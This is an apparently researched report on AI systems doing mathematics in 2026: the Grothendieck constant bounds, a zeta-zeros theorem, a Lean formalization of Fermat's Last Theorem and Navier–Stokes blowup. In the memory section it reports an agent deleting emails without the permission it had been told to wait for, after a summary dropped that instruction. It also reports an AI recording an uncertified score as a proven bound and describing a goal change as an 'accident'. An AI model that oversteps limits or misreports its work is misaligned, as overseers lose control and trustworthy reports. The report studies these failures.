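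The system therefore considered inequalities of the form

b₃ ≥ (1 + λ)b₁ − (λ + 5/6),

where the parameter λ sets the slope. For a random plane, the two sides are always equal. With λ = 1 the inequality becomes

b₃ ≥ 2b₁ − 11/6.

We can check the inequality on an equal mixture of the two schemes described above. For the random plane, both sides are 1/6. For the cubic–quintic scheme, the left side is almost zero and the right side is about −0.070. The mixture has b₁ ≈ 0.941. Its left side is b₃ ≈ 0.083 and its right side is about 0.048, so the inequality still holds.

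To see why it puts a ceiling on γ, recall that Krivine's method has to cancel the curve. At strength γ this is possible only if

γ/b₁ + |b₃|γ³/b₁⁴ + … ≤ 1,

where none of the remaining terms is negative. If b₁ is at most 11/12, the first term alone keeps γ from exceeding 11/12. If b₁ is larger, the inequality forces b₃ to be positive, and the second term becomes too big. Suppose b₁ is 0.95. Then b₃ is at least 0.0667. At γ = 11/12 the first term is 0.965 and the second is at least 0.063, which makes 1.028. Saha and colleagues prove that the sum exceeds 1 in the same way for every b₁ from just above 11/12 up to 1, the largest possible value. No scheme can therefore do better than γ = 11/12, and

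K_G ≥ π/(2 × 11/12) = 6π/11 ≈ 1.7136.

This settles the first decimal of K_G, which is 7.

All of this depends on proving the inequality for every scheme, and the team intervened a third time at this step. Smaller values of λ give better bounds, and the system tended to aim for the best bound it could prove. The team wanted to know first whether the method gave any new bound, so they told the system to choose a value of λ for which it could finish the proof, check the proof completely and write it up.

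In session 57 the system found that λ = 1 would work. Its proof separates the region where the row and column divisions assign the same sign from the one where they assign opposite signs. Agreement adds to both b₁ and b₃, and disagreement subtracts from both. A large b₁ requires a lot of agreement, which forces a positive contribution to b₃, and the proof limits how much of that contribution disagreement can cancel. This reduces a question about any number of dimensions to inequalities about functions of one variable. The coding agent certified these inequalities in interval arithmetic.

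Sessions 58 to 64 looked for errors. They found a gap in the step from finite mixtures to general ones, an inequality applied in the wrong direction, and a small defect in the coverage of the computer check. The system repaired all three, and it had a complete write-up about a day after the idea in session 56. The team later verified the proof themselves and revised the text. The system went on to smaller values of λ within a week:

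| λ | Ceiling on γ | Lower bound on K_G | Status at the end of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11/12 ≈ 0.917 | 6π/11 ≈ 1.7136 | Proved, and verified by the team |
| 0.8 | 49/54 ≈ 0.907 | 27π/49 ≈ 1.7311 | Passed the system's own checks |
| 0.7 | 46/51 ≈ 0.902 | 51π/92 ≈ 1.7415 | Passed the system's own checks |
| 0.5 | 8/9 ≈ 0.889 | 9π/16 ≈ 1.7671 | Needs an inequality that remained open |

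Later steps in the project built on earlier ones. The failed upper-bound search gave reason to expect a ceiling, the target of 0.93669 showed that a crude ceiling would be enough, and the failed attempts at mixtures explained why the condition had to be linear. It's less clear how much of the archive the proof needed. Nobody gave a fresh model the team's instructions without the earlier sessions, and the decisive steps took only a day or so once the team asked for a general theory.

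In October, Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026) superseded these bounds in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, proving that K_G lies between 1.773 and 1.7799. They used AI tools for both the search and the certification. Their numerical results suggest a value near 1.779. No inequality in the table could have given the lower bound of 1.773, since even λ = 0.5 gives at most 1.767.

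But their theory also suggests that session 56 had found the right kind of condition. Heilman and colleagues proved that a linear inequality in all the coefficients b₁, b₃, b₅ and so on, with suitable weights, gives K_G exactly. The system's inequality is a special case that uses only the first two coefficients. The same theory turns each such inequality into tables with a large ratio. Li and colleagues had presented their bound as the first that doesn't construct hard tables. That is true of their proof, but their bound now looks less different from the older ones.

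### What the summaries lost

During work on the lower bound, a false record entered the project's memory. In session 4 the system had built a fast program for scoring possible upper bounds, with an explicit warning that its scores were safe only for exploration. The warning was lost in later rewrites of the summary, and in session 44 the system recorded one of these uncertified scores, 1.7802243, as its best upper bound.

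In session 8, the system had proved a criterion that showed the session 44 result to be invalid, but the criterion was lost in a handover between sessions. It was proved again from scratch 25 days later, during a test of the record, and the record was invalidated. The archive had contained both the warning and the criterion throughout, but the system made its decisions in each session from the summary, which included neither.

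The withdrawn number turned out to be a true upper bound. In October, Peng (2026) proved in *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality* that K_G is less than 1.77987164, with substantial help from OpenAI's Codex, according to MathWorld's *Grothendieck's Constant*. But in July the system had no valid argument for the withdrawn number, and a later session that trusted the record would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which schemes were worth developing.

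Other experiments show how easily a summary can lose a warning like this. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study "side constraints", instructions that leave the task unchanged but restrict how an agent may do it. They asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and told it not to act until they gave permission. Across 100 sessions, it deleted nothing while it had the full conversation. After a model summarised the conversation and the user sent a message such as "continue", the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

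In larger tests, the summaries kept an average of only 17% of side constraints. Wang and colleagues raised this to more than 90% by having a model extract the constraints separately and attach them to the summary. Several systems in the previous section also keep such conditions in separate records. The warning about the scoring program was much like a side constraint, because the search could continue without it. A summary focused on what the next session needs to continue will tend to drop this kind of information.

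Repeated rewriting adds to the damage. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any notes. They gave it the correct solutions and had it write down general lessons, which it revised after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated revision caused the drop. One cause Zhang and colleagues identify is that lessons lose the conditions under which they apply.

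Stronger models also did worse. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of a set of puzzles without memory. With memory and full control over its own notes, it reached 80% at its best but only 68% after 400 steps. Keeping the raw records worked about as well as distilling them into lessons. In another test, reported in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), AI assistants lost 53 percentage points of their accumulated knowledge within three rounds of summarising. These experiments involved emails, puzzles and everyday assistants, so their percentages don't carry over to mathematics, but the kind of loss is the same, and the Grothendieck project rewrote its summary far more than three times.

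### Strong execution, weaker judgement

Li and colleagues conclude that their system was strong at technical execution, limited in research judgement and fragile in handling the research state. Their main evidence for its technical strength is the proof of the lower bound, which was long and combined several areas of mathematics. The system developed the proof with little help after the team had decided what to prove, and specialists judged the proof's central steps to be new.

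As evidence for the second claim, they cite the seventh variation and the system's general tendency to value numerical evidence over theorems, and sharp results in special cases over cruder general ones. They think the system was capable of the necessary reasoning. When they told it to step back and look for a common pattern, it usually did this well, but it failed to recognize on its own when to do it.

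Heilman had a similar experience working on the same constant with an older model. In the acknowledgements of *A Lower Bound for Grothendieck's Constant* (2026), he writes that ChatGPT 5.2 helped with some lemmas and propositions but that many of its strategic suggestions were "of negative value". This is one mathematician's remark, but he made it in March, before the five-week project began, and it is consistent with what the AI co-mathematician team reported.

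The verdict still rests on a single project, and parts of it are hard to test. The team stepped in as soon as the seventh variation began, so nobody knows whether the system would have changed direction on its own in session 19 or session 60. A second run without instructions would have helped answer this, and it would have cost only about $5,400. The account also describes only three of the 40 or so instructions in detail, the ones that worked, so we learn less about how often human judgement was wrong.

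Judgement and memory are also hard to separate. Each of the fourteen sessions on special cases started from a record that listed special cases as progress. Continuing with them looks like poor judgement, but a mathematician with the same record might have made the same choice. If the summary no longer included the original suggestion about lower bounds by session 17, the seventh variation was partly a failure of memory.

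Judgement and execution are also hard to separate. In session 56 the system gave up precision to use a condition that would extend to mixtures. Li and colleagues say the system made this sort of decision unreliably, but it apparently could do so within a problem that the team had defined. Its difficulty was mainly with the direction of the whole project.

Finally, the results depend on the set-up. The team switched reasoning models partway through and kept changing how the harness stored information, so the five weeks don't measure any one system. Another harness might have given each session better access to the archive. The models dated from mid-2026, and a later section covers a longer project with a stronger model.

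### Finished papers as training data

Li and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from how developers train the models. Papers, textbooks and solved problems contain many examples of people proving lemmas and doing calculations, and developers can also train models on problems whose answers a computer can score. Much less material shows how mathematicians decide what to work on, since published papers leave most of that out. Long research projects are also expensive to use as training exercises, and any sign of success would take a long time to appear.

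Li and colleagues extend the explanation to memory. Deciding what to keep means predicting what the project will need later, and finished papers don't show which omissions caused trouble. They think that a model rewriting a summary drifts toward the style of such papers, which state results and leave out doubts. After enough rewrites, the summary still includes the record number but has lost the warning attached to it.

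Research on rewriting has found drift in the same direction. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models rewrote sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports. Most of the models made claims sound more certain about 1.5 to 2 times as often as less certain. The models also paraphrased their own paraphrases. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of the X-ray sentences sounded more certain than the original after one rewrite, and 40% after five. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first rewrite. Telling the models to preserve certainty reduced the bias toward confidence, but around 40% of the scientific rewrites still changed how certain the claim sounded.

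The drift can also be hard to see. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which Li and colleagues cite, describes how information becomes distorted as models translate a text back and forth between languages. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people who read texts that had gone through 100 retellings from one model to another found them more polished and credible than the originals, although the facts had deteriorated. Repeated rewriting may therefore introduce errors into a project's summary while making it more convincing to someone who relies on it to check the project.

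None of this shows that finished papers cause the bias. Belem and colleagues looked for a cause and did not find one. When they asked for a newspaper style, two of the models changed the certainty of about 75% of the sentences, which fits the idea that models imitate a genre. But human-written news reports about the same findings changed it in only 24% of cases, and models also distorted certainty in plain paraphrases, where there was no new genre to imitate. Whether a model seemed to believe a claim made no clear difference. Belem and colleagues also raise the possibility that later stages of training reward answers that sound helpful and decisive, which would produce the same bias even in models that had never read a mathematical paper.

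The explanation fits the loss of the session 4 warning better than the loss of the session 8 criterion. Finished papers omit warnings of that kind, but they normally include proved results, and the criterion was one. Its loss may simply show that a short summary can't hold everything. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people who retell a story also tend to keep the striking parts and lose the qualifications, so some of the bias may come from retelling in general.

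This explanation can be tested. If models lack judgement because they have seen too few examples of research in progress, training them on such examples should help. Li and colleagues propose using records that include failed approaches, strategic decisions and changing views of the evidence. If models trained on these records still opened a seventh variation of a failed search, something else would have to be the cause.

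## August 2026: an exploratory run on zeta zeros and an eleven-day formalization

In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude finished two very different mathematical projects. In the first, which had no plan and took about two days, an employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and it proved a theorem about a related question instead. In the second, dozens of Claude agents took eleven days to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They had a plan from the start, an argument that had been in print for about thirty years, but carrying it out meant proving almost 30,000 theorems that depend on one another.

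### The share of zeros on the critical line

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which one can picture as a point in the plane, and returns another. The points where it returns zero determine the pattern of the prime numbers. Apart from some zeros that mathematicians understand well, they all lie in a vertical strip. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann wrote that they very probably all lie on the line down the middle of the strip, the critical line. This is the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in August. (A later section covers its proof in November.)

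Mathematicians had meanwhile proved lower bounds on the share of zeros that lie on the line. Because there are infinitely many zeros, the share is measured among those up to a given height, as that height increases. Atle Selberg showed in 1942 that the share is positive, Norman Levinson raised the bound to a third in 1974, and from 2020 the record was 5/12, or 41.6%. Claude (2026), in *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function*, raised it to 67.2%. The proof doesn't show that any of the other zeros are off the line. Even a share of 100% would not settle the hypothesis, as Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* explains, because exceptions could exist but be too rare to affect the share.

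The result completes a line of work that began in 1973, when Hugh Montgomery used the primes to calculate a sum over pairs of zeros. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the sum implies that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that no two of them coincide. Baluyot, Goldston and colleagues (2025), in *Pair Correlation of Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function I*, build on their earlier discovery that the calculation doesn't need the hypothesis. Anthropic added credit to Aryan, who had started this part of the work, three days after its first announcement. Goldston and Suriajaya (2025), in *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line*, then showed that if the rest of Montgomery's argument also worked without the hypothesis, two thirds of the zeros would have to be on the critical line. The obstacle was a step that needs every term of a sum to be positive, which can fail for zeros off the line.

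Claude's proof gets around the obstacle with a matrix, a large table of numbers that encodes all the zeros in a range of heights. The matrix comes from work by André Weil, and in 2000 Enrico Bombieri studied how zeros off the line affect such matrices. The proof relies on the matrix's eigenvalues, a list of numbers that summarise it. In suitable units, a simple zero on the line contributes an eigenvalue of 1. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair contributes one positive eigenvalue and at most one negative one.

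Suppose the range contains 1,200 zeros. Montgomery's calculation then shows that the eigenvalues add up to about 1,200 and their squares to about 1,600. By a standard inequality, at least 1,200²/1,600 = 900 of the eigenvalues must be positive. Each zero on the line contributes at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does each pair of zeros off the line. At least 600 of the zeros must therefore be on the line. This lower bound of one half was Claude's first result.

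The step to two thirds also uses the size of the eigenvalues. If the zeros didn't affect one another, each zero on the line would add 1 to the sum of squares, and each off-line pair would add at least 4, since its positive eigenvalue is at least 2. With 600 zeros on the line and 300 pairs, the sum would be at least 1,800, which is over the limit of 1,600. With 800 zeros on the line and 200 pairs, it can be exactly 1,600, so at least 800 zeros are on the line. The zeros do affect one another, but the new ingredient, an inequality for matrices, shows that the same count still holds. A better choice of matrix gives the final 67.2%.

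A double zero on the line counts as two zeros and adds 4 to the squares, as does an off-line pair. Claude therefore proves, in a revised version of the paper, that two thirds of the zeros are both simple and on the line. Claude also estimates there that no argument using only this information could get beyond about 68.2%. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed a real new idea and that the result seems to provide one, but that he saw no way to get from there to the Riemann hypothesis.

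### Sixty subagents

Jarred Sumner, who posed the problem, is not a mathematician. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), he asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. About ten days later he opened a new conversation and told Claude to resume. The two sessions together used 31 million output tokens.

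Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* describes the second session in detail. Claude wrote this account from the logs, and no person edited it, though Anthropic also published long extracts from the logs. The main conversation acted as a coordinator and did almost no mathematics. It wrote briefs for subagents, read their final messages and decided what to start next. The subagents couldn't see the conversation or one another's work, except for files that the brief told them to read. Their briefs usually asked them to test their ideas on similar functions for which the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis is false, because an argument that also proves the hypothesis for those functions must be wrong.

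The first session had left a list of 106 ideas that had passed its own tests. The coordinator read them and concluded that each was a known theorem, a restatement of the hypothesis, a finite check that proves nothing in general, or nearly a tautology. It told Sumner there was no partial proof to resume. When he pressed it to try anyway, it used the list only to warn subagents away from old ideas.

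The next two waves of subagents all failed. They kept running into the same obstacle, which Sumner took as a sign of momentum, but the coordinator told him that finding the obstacle did not mean they had found a way past it. He then asked what steps would lead to a proof, received a list that ranged from modest tools to the hypothesis itself, and told the coordinator to attempt all of them at once. One subagent tried to construct a space whose geometry would imply the hypothesis, but found that the natural candidate had negative directions, which such a space must not have. The coordinator reported this as a failure and did nothing with it for twelve hours.

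That evening, Sumner asked for more ideas. The coordinator now saw a use for the negative directions. If each pair of zeros off the line produces exactly one negative eigenvalue, then a limit on the number of negative eigenvalues also limits the number of such pairs. The coordinator gave this idea to a subagent called E2. After about fifty minutes, E2 concluded that the number of negative eigenvalues is zero wherever one can calculate it from the primes, so it gives no information about zeros off the line. An hour and a half later, E2 counted the positive eigenvalues instead, which gave the share of one half. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* contains the log.

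In June, Li and colleagues' system needed help to do something similar. It kept looking for a better upper bound until people told it to use its failures to prove a lower bound. After its upper bound on the number of negative eigenvalues failed, E2 found the useful lower bound on the number of positive ones by itself. E2's change was smaller, made within one task over a few hours, and the model was different, so the two cases aren't cleanly comparable.

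The coordinator responded to E2's claim with "my prior is that it's wrong". It sent the proof to three referee subagents and told each to look for a particular kind of error. They found one gap and a way to repair it, and a fourth subagent made the repair rigorous. When Sumner asked for a better constant, another subagent worked for three hours and found the matrix inequality, but a server error stopped it before it had applied the inequality to the zeros. The coordinator read the unfinished file, checked the proof and wrote out how the inequality leads to two thirds. It then restarted the subagent with a checklist, and the subagent finished in eleven minutes.

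One question on the checklist was whether the argument also shows that the zeros are simple. The subagent tried to show this and concluded that it does not. After the draft circulated, other Claude instances acting as referees strengthened the theorem by noticing that the same inequality does show this if one groups the zeros differently.

The coordinator's launches, sorted afterwards by what they turned out to be for, were as follows. Two of the 60 never ran.

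| Purpose | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Found the core ideas of the proof | 2 |
| Attempted the hypothesis, without success or use | 30 |
| Helped the paper but not the main proof | 6 |
| Produced other results and tools | 7 |
| Checked claims | 13 |
| Searched the literature or wrote the paper | 2 |

About 38 hours after Sumner's first message, the coordinator had a final draft. Only other Claude instances had refereed it, and the coordinator recommended that a person read it next. Anthropic mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman then validated the argument, and outside experts Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper. Claude and another Anthropic employee also produced a Lean proof.

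### Who changed the goal

In the brief recorded in Anthropic's log, the coordinator asked whether the new route could reproduce a theorem like Selberg's, noted the existing record of about 40%, and said that such a proof would be very valuable even with a worse constant. This conflicts with Claude's account in an appendix to the paper, which calls the discovery an accident and says that this line of work "was not aimed at proportions of zeros at all". The coordinator had already moved from the Riemann hypothesis to a more realistic goal, and E2 found a way to reach it that was not in the brief. The result therefore reflects better research judgement than the word "accident" suggests, even if the coordinator expected something else from the brief.

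Sumner supplied almost no mathematics beyond three starting points for the early attempts, all of which failed. Anthropic describes most of his messages as variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself", and thinks they helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism. They may have, but nobody ran the same session without them to check.

Three of his decisions mattered more than the encouragement. He told Claude to go on after it had concluded that there was nothing to resume, he asked for new directions when almost everything had failed, and he asked for more than one half. Each time, the coordinator chose what to do, but it might not have done anything without the request. A simple program could perhaps have sent the first two messages whenever the work ran out. It is unclear whether Claude would have known when continuing was worthwhile, because a person made that choice each time and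 happened to be right.

Most of the run was a parallel search. Nothing in the proof traces back to the first session's output, so losing the record of those 650 failures would probably have caused little more than some repeated work. The coordinator had read a few old entries that used similar language, though, and it's unclear from the logs whether these prompted its idea. But the three subagents that mattered built on one another. The first failed but found the negative directions that shaped E2's brief, and the third started from E2's proof.

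### The first attempts at Fermat

For the second project, the agents knew the theorem was true and followed a published proof, Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument. A group led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been formalizing a more modern version since 2024, with funding until 2029. In that period, the group planned to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, without proving all of those results.

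Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, wanted to see how far Claude could get. Anthropic reports that the first attempts had some early success, but that the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind the platform used next, adds that agents duplicated one another's work.

The failed attempts still supplied roughly 700,000 lines of Lean, about 7% of the final proof, excluding automatically generated text. The agents had therefore been able to prove a great deal but had trouble organising it.

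### One lemma's path through Prove2Me

The attempt that worked used Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his colleagues had built for formalization by many agents at once. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains the platform with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. He proved that if more than half of them are chosen, at least one chosen corner has √n or more chosen neighbours. In an ordinary cube, for example, any five corners include one with at least two neighbours among the other four.

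One step of the proof is a lemma about networks. It concerns a symmetric matrix with a row and a column for each point, whose entries are 1, −1 or 0 where two points share a link and 0 everywhere else. The lemma is that the matrix's largest eigenvalue is no larger than the number of links at the point with the most links.

On Prove2Me, this lemma starts as a "card". An agent describes the lemma in ordinary language, lists the definitions and libraries it needs, and writes the statement in Lean with "sorry" in place of a proof. The platform accepts the card if the Lean code compiles, and after that nobody can edit the statement.

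Compiling doesn't show that a statement means what it should. A person must approve the statements of the main theorem, its definitions and a few milestones before the platform publishes them. An agent that has seen only the Lean code translates each one back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the original. Agents can add all other statements freely, because a bad helper lemma can't make the main theorem appear proved, and at worst nobody will be able to prove the lemma.

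Agents can use the lemma before anyone has proved it. In what Chen and colleagues call a proof-sketch, an agent imports the lemma and three other statements and derives Huang's theorem from them. In rough outline, one can choose the signs in the table for the whole cube so that half of the table's eigenvalues are √n and half are −√n. Keeping only the rows and columns of the chosen corners, which are more than half of all the corners, leaves a smaller table with at least one eigenvalue of √n or more. By the lemma, some chosen corner then has at least √n chosen neighbours. Lean checks this derivation, and the platform records that the theorem depends on the four imported statements.

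Another agent can now work on the lemma without downloading the rest of the project. It submits a separate file with exactly the same statement and a complete proof. The proof uses an eigenvector, a list of numbers that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table, and considers its largest entry, ignoring sign. Multiplying by the table replaces that entry with a sum of neighbouring entries, some with their signs changed. None of them is larger, so the entry can't grow by a factor of more than the number of neighbours. When all four imported statements have proofs, the platform automatically marks Huang's theorem as proved.

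An agent can also prove that a statement is false. In the same project, one agent had built a proof sketch on a statement that lacked a condition. A second agent disproved the statement, and the first published a corrected version, which completed this part of the proof.

Keeping statements and proofs in separate files also saves computing time. In an ordinary Lean project, changing a proof can force Lean to recheck everything that depends on it. On Prove2Me, other files depend only on the statement, which never changes. Agents are instructed to search the plain-language descriptions for an existing result before they add a new one.

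The graph of statements largely served as the research state. Anthropic says agents used it to decide what to prove next, and that this helped with their failing memory. An agent in a fresh session could look up which statements were still open and what depended on them, so it didn't need a summary of the last ten days. Unlike Ansatz's fact graph, which contains only accepted claims, Prove2Me's graph includes unproved ones, so it also serves as the plan.

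The evidence that Prove2Me made the difference is a before-and-after comparison, but the successful attempt also had a new harness and the salvaged code. DAPLab concludes that the environment matters as much as the model, but DAPLab helped build that environment. Chen and colleagues are more careful about their own smaller projects. In one, six agents on two consumer subscriptions formalized a textbook on decision problems in 151,000 lines. An earlier project by another team used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 to produce 130,000 lines on a different textbook. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents ran on newer models, so the figures don't measure how much the platform contributed.

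### Eleven days in August

The successful run began in the early hours of August 7. A person wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, and the agents wrote everything else, including the intermediate statements. Anthropic quotes two of Peng's instructions, "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", which set priorities but contain no mathematical ideas.

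According to the day-by-day timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, along with about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files. It has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. The agents produced about six billion output tokens, almost 200 times as many as the zeta project did.

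Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false statement, but an agent could have spent hours looking for one, and every theorem that relied on the statement would have stayed open. At about 10 a.m. on the ninth day, agents found that one statement was false. They corrected it and finished the whole branch above it by 1 p.m.

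On the third day, an agent planned a proof that relied on certain coefficients having bounded denominators. Another agent pointed out that they don't. The first agent dropped its plan but noted that the statement it was trying to prove might still be true. A summary can easily omit the distinction between a failed proof and a false statement, which can lead a project to abandon a good lemma.

The reviewers made mistakes too. On the last morning, a false lemma passed one review because the reviewer had argued a case in general terms. Another agent calculated the case and found a counterexample. That evening, about ninety minutes before the end, an agent objected to another lemma that had passed review. The reviewer had cancelled r from r·f = r·g to conclude that f = g. This fails on a clock face, where doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. The step is valid for maps that preserve addition,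 but the lemma also covered other maps. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found the error and decided to post a correction.

The agents were much worse at judging how long things would take. On the fourth day, they estimated in their shared plan that Ribet's theorem would take months, and they finished it a week later. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated "1–3 weeks" for the rest of Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients, and finished it at 9:40 that evening. On the tenth day, an agent completed a step labelled "weeks" in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part in another form.

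One agent also underestimated a lemma, expecting it to take a few days until another agent found that it needed Ribet's theorem. But in the cases that the timeline gives, the work usually went far faster than expected. The agents may have based their estimates on how long such work takes people, though the timeline doesn't establish this. These errors probably did little harm here, because dozens of agents were working in parallel on a known route. They could do more harm in an open project, where an agent that expects an approach to take months has good reason not to try it.

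At 10:01 p.m. on August 17, the last open statement was proved, and Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. The agents told the team to wait for a recheck before calling it formalized. The platform compares each proof only with the statements it imports, so nobody had yet compiled the whole chain together. The next morning, the team recompiled every theorem independently of the platform, and the day after, they built everything as a single Lean project. Two independent checking tools later confirmed the result.

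The proof is complete but hard to reuse. About two weeks later, the team asked Claude to assess it, and Anthropic published the assessment. Roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Searching the cards evidently did not stop agents from re-proving the same small facts in their own files. Updating to a newer version of Lean meant repairing 19% of the files individually. Claude also noted that the files have no comments and that nobody has refereed them as mathematics. They offer little of the human understanding that Thurston valued in proofs.

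### How much judgement a known proof leaves

One can object that the formalization was a very large exercise in technical execution. The published proof had already settled the hardest questions: which theorems to aim for, how to order them, and whether the approach works. An agent stuck on Ribet's theorem could rely on the existence of a proof, whereas Wiles did not know in the spring of 1994 whether his own could be repaired. Anthropic says that the novelty lies in the verification and contrasts this with its work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

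The objection is mostly right, but agents did make some decisions that people usually make. Chen and colleagues write that people should still choose what to formalize, divide it into milestones and judge whether a statement means what it should. In the Fermat run, agents did most of the dividing and judging. They also decided to prove several of the deep theorems only in the special cases that Fermat needs. This saved a great deal of work and is why Claude warns against citing those theorems as general results.

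Agents sometimes changed their approach to a proof as well. On the fifth day, one agent was stuck on classifying certain objects over a curve made of two lines glued together at several points. It dropped the geometric approach and used an algebraic theorem by John Milnor, which describes each such object by giving one on each line and a rule for gluing the two together. The same afternoon, another agent noticed it had been trying to prove a property that the next theorem didn't need. These were real decisions about what to do next, but each concerned one small part of a fixed plan.

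A known proof also makes it easier to keep track of progress. Nearly everything the agents needed to record in the Fermat project was a precise statement, and Lean could check whether an agent had proved it. In the Grothendieck project, the system spent fourteen sessions recording special cases as progress on a general lemma. On Prove2Me, the general lemma would have stayed open however many special cases the agents proved. But no one could have learned from the platform that it was time to stop refining special cases, or that the work from a failed search for an upper bound might contain a lower bound.

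The zeta project needed that kind of judgement but relied much less on memory, because it took about two days and its decisive chain had three steps. In the Fermat project, Claude kept a much longer chain intact. Almost every theorem depended on earlier ones, so losing the early results would have ended the project. Together, the projects show that Claude could change a goal in a short project and keep track of earlier results in a long one, but neither required it to do both.

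Formalization may still help with open problems. Anthropic reports that Claude has written many of its recent new results in Lean while still working on the proofs, and that it seems to use the unfinished code to test ideas, much as it uses numerical experiments. An agent working this way would at least find out early if a lemma it relied on had a gap.

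## September 2026: two routes to a Navier–Stokes solution

On September 7 and 8, 2026, two groups announced proofs that equations of fluid motion can break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, one of the Anthropic mathematicians who had checked the zeta proof, had worked with AI models for almost a year. OpenAI used thousands of agents, which worked for 88 hours and got further, settling the Navier–Stokes problem. The two times are not a fair comparison of thousands of agents with two people using AI tools, because the groups proved different theorems with different models, and OpenAI started after hearing a rumour about the other project.

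### Breaking a fluid with a smooth force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any external force. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. A second equation, ∇ · u = 0, means that nothing can compress the fluid. Viscosity evens out differences in speed, and mathematicians wanted to know whether it always does so fast enough. If not, a flow that starts smoothly could develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't move infinitely fast, so the equations would no longer describe them.

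The Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, offering a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. Statement A is that a smooth flow with no external force stays smooth forever in unlimited space, and B is the same claim for a space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D are that, in those two settings respectively, some smooth starting flow and some smooth external force lead to a breakdown. Because C allows an external force and A doesn't, a proof of C would win the prize without showing that A is false.

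The force has to stay smooth even at the moment of breakdown, because otherwise an infinite force could cause the breakdown. One can choose any flow and then calculate the force that would produce it. Suppose that a single speed v grows like 1/(1 − t), becoming infinite at t = 1. Under the law v′ = f, the required force is 1/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite. Under the law v′ = v² + f, the required force is zero, because the v² term supplies all the growth. A proof of C needs a flow like the second case, in which the fluid's own motion produces nearly all the growth.

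OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* gives such a flow for every positive viscosity. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on it within a bounded region for a limited time. The speed becomes unbounded at t = 1, although the total energy stays bounded. This proves C and D. The table shows how it relates to the other results.

| Announced in 2026 | Equations | External force | Who |
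|---|---|---|---|
| September 7 | Porous media, Boussinesq, Euler | Smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with Matei Coiculescu on porous media |
| September 8 | Euler | None | OpenAI |
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI |
| November | Euler | None | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu |
| November | Navier–Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster |

The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. The Boussinesq equations here describe a two-dimensional fluid whose warmer parts rise, and the porous media equation describes a fluid that seeps through a material such as sand.

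The November result on Navier–Stokes is stronger than OpenAI's because the fluid breaks down without an external force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that Alpöge and Buckmaster followed a strategy that experts had thought might work. They first computed an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. (The result on 593 spheres in 11 dimensions depended on a similar step.) They used AI heavily and have a Lean proof, though Tao thinks the paper still needs work before it is a professionally written proof. Tao also reports that Alpöge's next project is the Riemann hypothesis, which a later section covers.

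### A year with Claude and Codex

Alpöge and Buckmaster started from a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. It builds a singularity out of layers, each finer than the last. Alpöge and Buckmaster's *Blowup for the Boussinesq equations with smooth forcing* explains how this works when cold fluid lies above warm fluid. That arrangement is unstable, so buoyancy amplifies a faint ripple in the temperature. The ripple can stay small and still be very steep. For example, 0.01 × sin(10,000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 100.

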